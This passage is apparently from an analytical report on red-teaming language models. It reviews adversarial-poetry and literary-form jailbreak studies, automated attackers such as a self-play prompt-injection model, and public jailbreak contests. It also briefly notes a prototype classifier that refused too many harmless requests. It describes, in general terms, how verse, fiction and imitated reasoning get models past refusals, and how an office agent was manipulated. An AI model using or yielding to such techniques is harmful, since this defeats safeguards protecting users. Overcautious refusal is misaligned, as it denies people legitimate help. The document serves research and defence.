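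Adding rhyme turned seven of the 30 prose refusals into unsafe answers. To make the lines rhyme, the researchers had to replace some explicit words with synonyms, and this change in vocabulary, not the rhyme itself, caused the unsafe answers. Putting the explicit words back into poems also affected whether the model refused. The team concluded that these attacks accumulate odd stylistic features and avoid words that safety training has taught the model to refuse.

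Literary theory helped to set up this experiment, but the result gives little reason to look for an expert in metre. A tester with a thesaurus and a rough sense of verse might do nearly as well. The study covers only one model, with its reasoning mode switched off, and a model that reasons through a request in plain prose before answering may behave differently.

### Would more training data be enough?

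A sceptic could accept these results and still see no need for a theory of language, because verse, Latin and flattery are ordinary gaps in the training data that developers can close by adding examples. The rhyme experiment fits this account well, since Qwen3-14B seems to have learned to refuse certain words more reliably than the requests behind them.

There is some evidence that such training can generalise. Zeng and colleagues found that three defences designed to counter persuasion also worked against other kinds of attack. Persuasion also had a smaller effect in the second Wharton study, at 16 points rather than about 40, but the comparison is loose because the requests changed along with the models.

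Wei and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that scale alone would solve the problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train a model to do, so a larger model trained towards the same aims will still have the conflict. Mismatched generalisation could get worse, because a larger model has more abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. They argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. The point about mismatched generalisation partly supports the sceptic, though, since broader safety training is one way to deal with the mismatch.

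*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that techniques a model resists one at a time may succeed together, because safety training tends to fit the attacks it includes. Zeng's 40 techniques alone make 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three. Developers can't write examples for all of these in every genre and language, so they depend on the model generalizing to new cases. They also need harmless examples in each form, or the model may refuse harmless requests, such as a request to discuss sonnets.

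To help settle the disagreement, a developer could train a model to refuse harmful requests written in verse, then test it on harmful requests written as folktales, sermons and love letters, forms absent from its safety training. If the model still refused, more data would probably be enough, and knowing many genres would be of little lasting use to a red teamer. If it failed on every new form, developers would need a steady supply of unfamiliar forms, and people who have spent years reading them would be a sensible source.

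## What did the experiments with poems and other literary forms find?

The best-known experiments with literary attacks come from Icaro Lab in Rome, a collaboration between researchers at Sapienza University and the AI ethics company DexAI. The researchers put harmful requests into verse, fiction and other forms, and most of the models they tested became far more likely to comply. This is good evidence that those models have a weakness, but much weaker evidence that finding it requires a poet, because the researchers compared texts rather than groups of people.

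### The adversarial poetry study

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on 25 models from nine companies. The results below come from the paper's January 2026 revision.

For the first experiment, the researchers wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian. Each contained a harmful request about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulating people, or AI systems escaping control. Every model received every poem once, and 62% of the 500 answers were unsafe. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave no unsafe answers, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every poem unsafely. The two most successful poems worked on 84% of the models and the least successful on 24%.

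In the second, much larger experiment, the researchers took 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a public test set that covers 12 kinds of harm. They had the model DeepSeek-R1 turn each request into verse, with five of the hand-written poems as examples to imitate. They then gave all 25 models both the original requests and the poems. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8.08% for prose to 43.07% for verse.

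| Company | Unsafe answers to prose | Unsafe answers to verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, gave unsafe answers to 2.27% of the prose requests and 0.60% of the poems, an exception to the word "universal" in the paper's title. The other 24 models all did worse on the poems than on the prose, though some only slightly.

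Bisconti and colleagues don't report which requests worked only in verse, so it's unclear whether verse finds anything that ordinary jailbreaks miss. Those requests would matter most to a developer who already runs the standard jailbreaks. MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, had already tried established jailbreak techniques on requests of the same kinds, which raised the share of unsafe answers from about 20% to about 40%. Verse reached a similar level from a lower start, but the comparison is loose because MLCommons judged answers with its own system, which Bisconti and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce.

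### Checking the numbers

Some of the paper's summary statements don't match its tables. The abstract gives success rates up to 18 times higher in verse, while the introduction gives rates up to three times higher. Overall, the rate rose about fivefold. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max comes closest to the abstract's figure, with a rise from 2.93% to 55.44%, or nearly 19 times. The companies' averages rose by factors of roughly 2.5 to 10, so the introduction's figure is too low for most of them.

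The conclusion also overstates the effect of changing style. Safe answers fell from 92% to 57%, a serious drop but far short of the order-of-magnitude cut in refusal rates that the conclusion suggests is possible. The text gives figures of 45–55% for Anthropic's models on the hand-written poems, while the table lists 10%, 35% and 45%. The table is the safer source because its rows average to the reported 62%.

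The evidence that smaller models refuse more often than larger ones is mixed. Bisconti and colleagues observe this pattern among models from the same company, and suggest that small models may fail to decode the metaphors. GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 fit the pattern only weakly on the hand-written poems, with zero, one and two unsafe answers out of 20, and more convincingly on the machine-written poems. But of OpenAI's two open models, the smaller one complied more often in both experiments.

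The scoring raises a bigger question, because the three models that judged the answers were also among the 25 under test. Each judge voted on every answer, and two votes were enough to label it unsafe. One of the judges, DeepSeek-R1, had also written the verse.

Five people checked a sample of the outputs, and their agreement with the judges was strong, according to the researchers. The paper gives the sample size as 5% of all outputs in one passage, which would be about 3,000, and as 600 outputs with 2,100 labels in another. The second figure is more plausible because it fits the reported average of 3.5 labels per output. Those 600 outputs are about 1% of the 60,000 answers in the larger experiment.

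The judges also defined failure broadly. They counted an answer as unsafe if it gave instructions or technical details that would help someone do harm, or if it showed "affirmative or compliant engagement" with a harmful request. An attack could therefore count as successful even if the model agreed to help but produced nothing useful. This could happen fairly often with poems, since a model might respond to the imagery without giving any practical information.

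Bisconti and colleagues call their marking conservative and think the true rates of unsafe answers are probably higher. But in the same passage they note that model judges tend to label too many answers unsafe, which would make the true rates lower.

Even so, judging errors probably can't explain the whole result. Suppose every unsafe answer to a prose request was a false alarm. The judges would then have wrongly flagged about 8% of safe answers. If they made the same mistakes on answers to poems, and caught every answer that really was unsafe, the true rate for verse would be

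(0.4307 − 0.0808) ÷ (1 − 0.0808) ≈ 0.38

or 38%. It would be higher still if the judges missed some. To make the effect disappear, the judges would have to raise false alarms far more often for poems than for prose. The lab's later work counts against that. Sorokoletova and colleagues had people verify the labels on all of Qwen3-14B's answers, and still found 10% unsafe for prose and 47% for verse.

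### Was it the verse?

Bisconti and colleagues set out to compare poems with equivalent prose requests, but they report only the 62% figure for the 20 hand-written poems, with none for the prose versions. Models might also have answered many of the same requests if they had been written in prose.

A small experiment in the lab's later paper suggests this is a real possibility. Sorokoletova and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 20 pairs of requests, each with a poem and a prose version, covering the same four areas of risk. People marked the answers. Seven of the poems and six of the prose requests drew unsafe answers. Sorokoletova and colleagues don't state whether these were the original 20 poems, and with so few pairs, a large difference between verse and prose could easily go undetected. Still, the prose requests succeeded 30% of the time, so the 62% success rate can't simply be credited to verse.

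The larger experiment has a prose baseline, but turning a request into a poem changes several things at once. The poems in the later paper were much longer and less explicit than the prose, and the instructions for writing them called for disguising the request as well as putting it into verse. A better control would be a third version of each request, in prose but as long and indirect as the poem. If that version worked as well as the poem, the effect would not depend on verse.

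Rewording a request in prose can also change how often models refuse it. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026), researchers gave eight models requests for help with scientific misconduct. When the researchers turned these into questions about whether the action was acceptable, refusals rose from 52% to 88%. This 36-point shift is about as large as the shift from prose to poetry, though in the opposite direction. The rewording also changed what the user was asking for, which a good control for the poems would have to avoid.

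*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) comes closer to the control that the poetry study lacks. Its researchers found that small models refused more requests when a prefix claimed legal authority, such as that of a lawyer. They then reworded the prefixes, keeping the length and style the same, to check that the claim and not the phrasing caused the increase. Out of 200 requests, a Llama model refused 11 with one wording of the lawyer prefix and 12 with the other, while another model, Apertus, refused 34 and 57. The claim still increased refusals after the rewording, but for Apertus the wording alone made a considerable difference. Wording could also have made a difference for many of the models that refused a request in prose and answered it in verse.

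### Stories, sermons and memoirs

The lab next tested fiction. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 short stories containing harmful material and asked 26 models to analyse the stories using a method from folklore studies. The attacks succeeded 71.3% of the time on average. The researchers had predicted that the stories would work better than equivalent requests in direct or fictional prose, but they published no results for those requests, so the prediction remains untested.

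The 71.3% figure is also uncertain, and the evidence supports nothing more precise than "about 70%". Some tables give it as the result for all 40 stories and others for the ten best. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a rate of 35% in the text and 33% in the table. Two models score 94%, which is impossible with one attempt at each of 40 stories, since 37 successes would be 92.5% and 38 would be 95%. Either some answers are missing or some stories were run more than once.

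In April 2026 the lab published a larger test that needed no human writers. For *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), Galisai, Cifani and colleagues again took requests from AILuminate and had a DeepSeek model rewrite them in five forms: a story, an official document, a fragmentary text, a theological dispute and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. The set has 7,047 items, and the results cover 31 models. The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time. The success rate for the rewritten ones ranged from 37% for the memoir to 65% for the theological dispute.

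The overall rate for rewritten requests appears as 55.75% in one place and 55.14% in another. The first is the simple average of the 31 models' rates and the second may pool all the answers, but the difference hardly matters. The list of tested models is also slightly inaccurate, since it includes GPT-5.4 nano, which has no results, and omits MiniMax M2.7, which has results.

The benchmark's most useful result is that rewriting the requests changed how models ranked. Judging by the increases that Galisai and colleagues report, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed on under 2% of the original requests and Anthropic's models on about 3%. On the rewritten requests, Kimi K2.5 failed 74% of the time and Anthropic's models 17%. A developer or regulator who tested only with plain requests would have rated Kimi slightly safer. Individual models varied even more on the rewritten requests, from 9% for Claude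 Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash.

These rates don't measure the effect of style alone, though, because every rewritten request also gives the model a new task, such as interpreting a text or settling a dispute. Chapter summaries got the imaginary bookshop's chatbot to reveal the murderer's name without any change of style, and an analytical task might work the same way. The benchmark has only plain requests without the task and rewritten requests with it. To separate the two effects, researchers would also need plain requests with the task and rewritten requests without it.

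Five models appear in all of the lab's large tests, which allows a rough comparison:

| Model | Plain requests | Machine-written verse | Hand-written poems | Hand-written stories with a task | Five machine-written forms with a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 1% | 10% | 33% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1% | 9% | 50% | 57% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4% | 23% | 65% | 77% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5% | 43% | 70% | 88% | 64% |
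| Llama 4 Scout | 12% | 50% | 70% | 94% | 62% |

The columns for machine-written verse and the five machine-written forms are the most comparable, because a DeepSeek model wrote both from AILuminate requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly all the verse but failed on about a quarter of the items that came with a task. GPT-OSS 120B, one of OpenAI's open models, failed on 9% of the verse and 56% of the items with a task. For these two models, the task may well have contributed more to the failures than the style did. The comparison is only suggestive, because the forms and the marking also differed.

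The benchmark's marking was probably less favourable to the models. Galisai and colleagues told the judges to mark an answer as unsafe whenever they were uncertain. Their published instructions gave the judges the model's answer but not the request that prompted it. People reviewed only answers that had no majority or were flagged as uncertain. Three judges choosing between two labels always produce a majority, so people may have reviewed very few answers.

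The harms also vary in seriousness, but each failure counts equally. The benchmark covers legal, financial and health advice as well as weapons and violent crime, so answering a question about voting too confidently counts the same as helping with a weapon. Requests for advice about elections had the highest success rate of any category, at 69%. Weapons requests still succeeded 57% of the time after rewriting, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused all the ones they received.

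### What outsiders made of it

The lab kept its poems secret, apart from a harmless example about baking a cake. *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, a post on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, objects to this and calls for the data to be released. A reader's comment there repeats a harsher charge by David Gerard, a critic of the AI industry, that the paper is marketing. Seven of its ten authors have an affiliation with DexAI, which could gain from publicity about unsafe models. This makes it more important for someone else to repeat the experiment, though it doesn't make the results wrong. The follow-ups described here all come from the same lab.

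The most detailed criticism from a humanities scholar is in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* by Queiroz (2025), who works at an institute of arts and a graduate programme in linguistics in Brazil. He ran no tests of his own. He mainly objects that the researchers treated "poetry" as one thing, without controlling for metre, rhyme, line breaks or figures of speech, so the cause might be complexity or novelty rather than verse. He also worried about circularity, since language models wrote the poems and marked the answers. Later work weakens some of his criticisms. The January revision includes the results by model and by type of harm that he found missing, and Sorokoletova and colleagues went on to test individual poetic devices.

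Queiroz also pointed out that nobody knew whether the effect held in Portuguese, which has some 260 million speakers. Testing this would be difficult because the same Portuguese line may have nine syllables or ten, depending on how a reader runs neighbouring vowels together. A program that assigned each line a fixed metre could therefore mislabel the feature being studied. He suggested including rap and Brazilian traditions such as *repente*, a form of improvised sung verse. This is a useful contribution from someone trained in the humanities, but it concerns the design and interpretation of the experiment and doesn't depend on skill at writing attacks.

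Queiroz thought experimental prose in the tradition of Gertrude Stein and James Joyce might beat verse because models would find it harder to recognise. The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark has since partly tested this prediction. Its closest form to such prose, the stream-of-consciousness memoir, did worst of the five forms tested. This isn't really a fair test of Joyce's style, since a language model wrote the memoirs and each came with a task. Still, the result suggests that literary intuition about which form will work can be as mistaken as technical intuition.

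The companies said little in public. *Poetry can trick AI chatbots into ignoring safety rules, new research shows* (Farrant, 2025) reports that the lab alerted all of them before publication and offered them the full dataset. According to the article, only Anthropic had replied, confirming that it was reviewing the study. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI didn't answer the reporter who wrote Wired's *Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), so it isn't clear whether any developer changed a model as a result of the study.

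The failure rates are becoming outdated. The newest models in the benchmark, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are from early 2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-5.4's failure rate is a poor guide to theirs, particularly because developers have known about the poems for a year.

### Who wrote the poems?

Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers, said in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that they wrote the 20 poems themselves: "We had no specialized author writing the prompts." He described their literary ability as limited, and as far as anyone has reported, none of them had graduate training in poetry. Some of the press still took the study as a tribute to poets. Lit Hub's *Can “adversarial poetry” save us from AI?* joked that the heroine of the *Terminator* films should have had a master's degree in poetry.

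The researchers had humanities as well as technical expertise. Pierucci has a background in philosophy, and the lab's work combines engineering, computer science, linguistics and philosophy, though it has no poets. The idea of using poetry came partly from computer security. The researchers knew that a computer-generated string of near-gibberish could disable a model's refusals, and they wondered whether poetry might have a similar effect as another kind of unexpected input. No one has published who wrote which poem, so we can't tell whether the philosopher's poems worked better than the engineers'.

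Pierucci thought people still wrote better poetry than machines, since the hand-written poems had succeeded more often, and he wondered whether better poets would have reached 100%. Queiroz instead took the result to mean that even mediocre poets could succeed. He called the verse rudimentary, though he was judging only from the cake poem.

Pierucci's first conclusion relies on the gap between 62% and 43%, but the two sets of poems made different requests, and the hand-written set was partly in Italian. The paper's heading for the hand-written set's results also refers to the "Top 20" poems, so the researchers may have picked them from a longer list. If they picked the most successful ones, the 62% would be too high for a fair comparison.

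The gap between hand-written and machine-written poems shrinks when the requests are matched more closely. The seven hand-written poems in the paper's table about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons succeeded 53% of the time on average, while the machine-written poems in AILuminate's nearest category succeeded 45% of the time. The difference is about 7 points, compared with 19 for the full sets. Six poems about cyberattacks averaged 78% and raised the overall hand-written average, which would have been 55% without them. People may still have written the better attacks, but the choice of subject seems to account for a good part of their lead.

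## Can a machine do what the writer does?

A developer may need a poet only once, to discover that verse gets past a model's refusals. After Icaro Lab's researchers had written a few poems, a language model produced 1,200 more. Programs also attack far faster than people can. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), a report by the builders of an automated tool, describes 7,727 attempts in about three hours, or roughly 43 a minute.

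Those attempts combined only three types of attack with five ways of transforming the text, so the tool mostly added quantity. A writer might instead invent a form of attack, vary it so that the developer isn't testing the same poem a thousand times, or adapt it when a model resists. Programs now do much of the varying, and in at least one kind of attack the best programs adapt better than people do. It's harder to tell whether people are still better at inventing attacks.

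### Filling a grid

An automated attacker tends to repeat a few ideas unless it is made to vary them. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method, addresses this with quality-diversity search, which looks for many good solutions that differ from one another instead of a single best one. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), it was the first method to attack language models this way.

Suppose a developer lists ten kinds of risk, such as fraud and discrimination, and ten styles of attack, such as misspelling and role-play. These form a grid of 100 cells, and each cell holds the best attack found so far for its combination. The program picks an attack from the grid and a target cell, and a language model rewrites the attack to fit that cell. A model judge compares the new version with the attack already there, and the program keeps the more effective one. Because the judge compares attacks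 only within a cell, a strong attack about fraud can't replace a weaker one about discrimination.

However, the program varies its attacks only in ways that someone has specified. If nobody lists sermons as a style, the grid has no cell for them. Attacks within the grid can also be repetitive. *OpenRT* (2026) compared automated methods and scored Rainbow Teaming close to zero for variety because it wrote almost identical prompts for different requests. Methods that used several models together, or revised an attack repeatedly, scored much higher. But more varied methods did not always succeed more often. One repetitive method succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2, while a highly varied one succeeded 11% of the time.

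### Rewarding novelty

Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which a program makes an attempt, receives a score and adjusts itself so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. If the score counts only success, the program soon repeats whatever works. In 2024 OpenAI observed that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that failed. It therefore rewarded attacks both for succeeding and for differing from earlier attempts.

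Suppose one kind of attack works 90% of the time and another works 60%. A program rewarded only for success will settle on the first. If novelty adds up to half a point to the reward, the hundredth copy of the first attack scores 0.9 on average and the first example of the second scores 1.1, so the reward now favors exploring.

Attackers trained without such a reward still lose variety. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, rewarded attackers only for success. In three training runs, the variety of the attacks on each request fell by 37% to 39%, while the success rate kept rising. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports a similar collapse "onto a narrow set of framings". The usual remedies didn't help, because they encourage variety in wording rather than strategy.

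Success and variety sometimes increase together. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that the more successful trained attackers also tended to be more varied, although an untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers.

Language models may be particularly limited in how much they vary their style. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The two sets were almost equally varied in meaning, but the average distance in style between two human essays was about four times that between two machine essays. A model asked for a thousand attacks might likewise change the subject matter but keep the same style. Essays differ from attacks, though, and a model can imitate other styles when asked.

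### Borrowed voices

In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) started with RainbowPlus, a successor to Rainbow Teaming, and gave its attacking model a description of a person to imitate. Some personas were red-teaming experts, such as a political strategist or a historical revisionist. Others were ordinary users, such as a stay-at-home mother or a yoga instructor. The researchers wrote those four, and a program generated others to suit each request.

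OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 2,000 attack prompts for each condition, based on harmful requests from HarmBench. It also answered the prompts and judged the answers. In the table, a higher variety score means that the prompts shared fewer words.

| Method | Attack success rate | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus (baseline) | 11% | 0.61 |
| Generated expert personas alone | 16% | 0.63 |
| Generated ordinary-user personas alone | 8% | 0.66 |
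| Baseline with generated experts | 23% | 0.62 |
| Baseline with generated ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 |
| Baseline with political strategist | 18% | 0.49 |
| Baseline with historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 |
| Baseline with stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 |
| Baseline with yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 |

On their own, the generated experts succeeded about 45% more often than the baseline. The generated ordinary users were less successful than the baseline but more varied. The historical revisionist had the highest success rate, but this may not be evidence for the value of historians, because the researchers suspect that the persona worked by setting requests in the past, which the baseline already did. Relying on one device would also help explain the persona's low variety score.

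Deng and colleagues warn that personas can be stereotyped and are far from capturing real people's expertise and experience. In their own results, for example, "homemade" and "discreetly" were among the words most typical of the mother persona's successful attacks. A "poet" persona would similarly show how a language model portrays poets. Deng and colleagues suggest that people could instead supply concrete examples of strategies from their own backgrounds.

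The follow-up covered six models. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 15% for the baseline and 22% with generated experts added. Neither the mother persona nor the yoga instructor persona beat the baseline this time.

The team also asked 11 people who evaluate or red team AI for a living to write personas and work with the program's suggestions. The attacks the program wrote from their personas surprised all 11. Ten had based a persona on themselves, but those writing in the first person were more reluctant to pursue harmful content. One said, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." Novelists might find this work easier because they routinely invent characters who say things the novelists wouldn't, but the study didn't test that.

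The participants thought the tool was useful, though they still rewrote a lot by hand while using it. They worked without help for about ten minutes and then, later in the same visit, with the personas for about thirty, so practice and extra time could account for some of the benefit.

### When the target resists

A fixed set of attacks, however varied, poorly represents an attacker who can see a refusal and try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 500 human competitors together succeeded in every scenario, while fixed attacks succeeded in none. Automated attacks that adapted to the target also did well, breaking most of the study's 12 defences more than 90% of the time, although the defences' developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

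The human result pools everyone's efforts, so it is higher than any one competitor's. On 29 scenarios that both sides attempted, a single run of the automated search succeeded in 69%. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

Nasr and colleagues also explain why it's hard to set a fair budget. A limit on the number of messages favours people, who think between attempts, while a limit on hours favours a program that can send dozens of messages a minute. An average over all competitors would include many beginners, so a developer would learn little from it about what a skilled attacker could do.

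By July 2026 the comparison looked very different, at least for prompt injection. OpenAI had trained an attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which attacker and defender learn by competing. It later used GPT-Red on GPT-6 Astra. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues describe the training procedure in *GPT-Red* (2026). In each round, the defending model has a task, such as handling someone's email, and the attacker may alter one piece of text the defender will read. The attacker drafts something, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises before submitting a final version. The attacker gets a reward if the defender follows the planted instructions, and the defender gets one for resisting and finishing the user's task.

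In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI then used several defenders with different strengths, so the attacker had to look for each one's weakness. Some attacks worked on one defender but failed on others, which is consistent with the attacker adapting to its target.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a human competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's shorter account, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human attackers in 13%. Even GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model without GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the human attackers when it wrote a single attack without being able to test it first, and it did better when it could.

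GPT-Red also attacked a working AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

GPT-Red's results cost more to obtain than the human attackers' did, because OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. But a developer that has already paid for the training can reuse the attacker cheaply, so the human attackers' disadvantage grows with every new test. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and the model then resisted all the human attacks saved from the competition. Hiring people to write more injections of the same kinds would now be a poor use of money.

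Prompt injection suits this training because success is usually easy to check. A program can see whether the agent sent the file or changed the price. Judging whether a conversation has drifted into harmful advice is harder, and OpenAI used rubrics to score such cases. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content and on multi-turn attacks. OpenAI plans to extend the training to both. Any advantage a dramatist has is probably in these kinds of attack, so the 84% figure doesn't show whether the machine or the dramatist is ahead.

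### Inventing a form

GPT-Red invented an attack as well as adapting existing ones, so it did not depend on people for every new idea. During training, an early version discovered that a model could mistake planted text for its own reasoning if the text imitated that reasoning closely enough. A literary critic might call this pastiche. The attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6. Researchers outside OpenAI discovered the same attack at about the same time.

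Wallace and colleagues add in a footnote that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. This is plausible, since a program trained on a particular set of tasks is unlikely to search beyond them, but the paper gives no example.

Other developers are trying to automate invention more directly. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an AI agent edits the code that defines an attack strategy, runs an experiment, and keeps the change or reverses it. It also takes notes on what it has learned about the target. Its score combines success with variety, novelty and coverage. A high novelty score means an attack differs from previous ones, but it could still expose a known weakness.

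*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) gives a less optimistic account of earlier attempts at invention, some of which produced only a few dozen new tactics over many trials. It recommends making new combinations of tactics that people have already documented. Under that approach, a new tactic is valuable to the program no matter who invented it.

In Icaro Lab's experiments, people chose the literary forms even when a model did all the writing. Choosing them took some knowledge of literature but no great skill at writing it. People may still be better than models at thinking of forms far from anything in an attacker model's training, but only a handful of cases support this, and GPT-Red's pastiche is evidence against it.

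### Supplying the first examples

People also influence automated attackers through the instructions they write. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a model to turn five sets of instructions written for human red teamers into 45 versions. They gave each version to the same automated attacker, which made 22,500 attacks in all on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The type of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success nearly as much as the choice of target model did.

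This experiment used only five original texts, so some other difference between them could explain the apparent benefit of examples. Feffer and colleagues conclude that "Automation does not remove humans from the loop". Someone does have to decide what the attacker should look for, but that person could be an engineer or a lawyer, and in this experiment a model did much of the rewriting.

Several of these teams nevertheless arrive at a similar division of labour, with people providing a few good examples and machines extending them. *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests training defenders on stylistically varied jailbreaks from outside sources, which would help even if the automated attacker kept to a narrow range of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found GPT-Red easy to steer with a few examples or general guidance. OpenAI has already turned the findings of its human red teamers into tests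 that it can repeat automatically on later models.

None of these teams compared examples by trained writers with examples by technical red teamers, so the case for hiring writers to supply examples is reasonable but unproven. It's strongest for long conversations and unfamiliar genres, where automated attacks have been tried less, and weak for prompt injection, where automated attackers already do better than most people.

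Icaro Lab's model needed only five poems to imitate, so under this arrangement a poet who spends a month writing more of the same kind would probably add little. The developer would do better to spend that month's pay on several writers from different traditions, asking each for a few samples of a form that its automated attacker has never used.

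## What do public competitions and amateur attackers show?

Thousands of people have attacked language models for fun or for prize money, and competition organisers have collected more than two million of their attempts. At least one person with a background in psychology won prizes in two of these contests, so a technical degree isn't essential. It's harder to tell whether humanities training helps, because organisers rarely report what entrants studied, and each contest's rules favour some skills over others.

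### The first amateurs

Inie and colleagues held their 28 interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, when formal red teams for language models barely existed. The researchers first approached the most active participants in online discussions of attacks, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The group included an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. But most of the job titles were technical, such as software engineer and penetration tester, and the employers included Microsoft and Google.

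Half of the 28 people had a graduate degree. Inie and colleagues list each person's level of education but not the subject, so their table doesn't show whether any of those degrees were in the humanities.

The interviews yielded a list of 12 strategies and 35 techniques for attacking models. Labels for passages in the transcripts include "fictional conversation", "framing", "human persuasion" and "play into narrative". One interviewee described people borrowing patterns from religious services. So a mostly technical group was already using fiction and rhetoric within weeks of ChatGPT's release, apparently with little help from novelists.

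The study can't show who was best at attacking models, because Inie and colleagues didn't measure success. They wanted to map the range of things people did, so they mostly avoided counting how many interviewees did each one. They also looked for people who shared their attacks publicly, so they would have missed anyone who kept their attacks private.

A user study by Yu and colleagues comes closer to measuring ability. According to Inie and colleagues' summary, it had 92 participants from different backgrounds, and people without computing training or expertise in language models managed to jailbreak the models. Participants who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often. Self-ratings are a rough measure of knowledge, but this suggests that familiarity with jailbreaking is useful whatever someone's degree. Some participants imitated existing jailbreaks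 or had an AI help write new ones, so a beginner's success doesn't necessarily show a talent for language.

### The contests and their records

The first large contests, both in 2023, made very different demands on entrants. HackAPrompt, held online, gave them weeks to solve ten puzzles. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes how each puzzle gave a model an ordinary job, such as translating a sentence, and entrants had to make it print a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key instead. They solved nine puzzles within a few days, but nobody solved the tenth, in which they could type only emojis.

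Participants in the red teaming challenge at DEF CON in August 2023 had 50 minutes each to attack language models. Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023) describes a game board of tasks, with 20 points for getting a model to make a false claim about a historical figure or event and 50 for getting it to show bias against a particular group. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' summary, which puts the number of participants at 2,244. The organisers' initial data, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, contains 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, or about nine messages per conversation, counting both sides. It is a rare large record of multi-turn attacks, in which a dramatist's skills might show, although participants had to divide their 50 minutes between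 tasks.

DEF CON's 2024 contest was closer to auditing. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how participants tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and earned cash for showing that its documentation left out something it should disclose. A panel representing the model's safety programme judged their reports.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a harder target. For a week in February 2025, anyone could try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a version of Claude. Separate programs screened both the questions and the answers. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. In an earlier two-month test of a prototype, none of the 183 participants found one jailbreak that worked on all ten of its questions. They failed partly because the prototype was too strict for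 ordinary use and refused too many harmless requests.

Security companies run contests too. Pangea's *An Ethical Hacker's Mindset Leads to Victory* reports on one in which players had to trick a model into revealing secret phrases. More than 1,000 people entered, but only 86 reached the final room.

| Contest | Scale | Prizes | What entrants had to produce | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt 1.0, 2023 | 2,800+ people, 600,000+ prompts | $37,500 | A fixed phrase or a hidden key | Schulhoff and colleagues |
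| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 people, 17,000+ conversations | Graphics processors | Failures on 21 topics, including bias and misinformation | OODA Loop |
| DEF CON, 2024 | 495 people | Cash bounties | Evidence of an undisclosed flaw | *To Err is AI* |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | 339 people, 300,000+ chats | $55,000 | Answers to eight forbidden questions | Anthropic |
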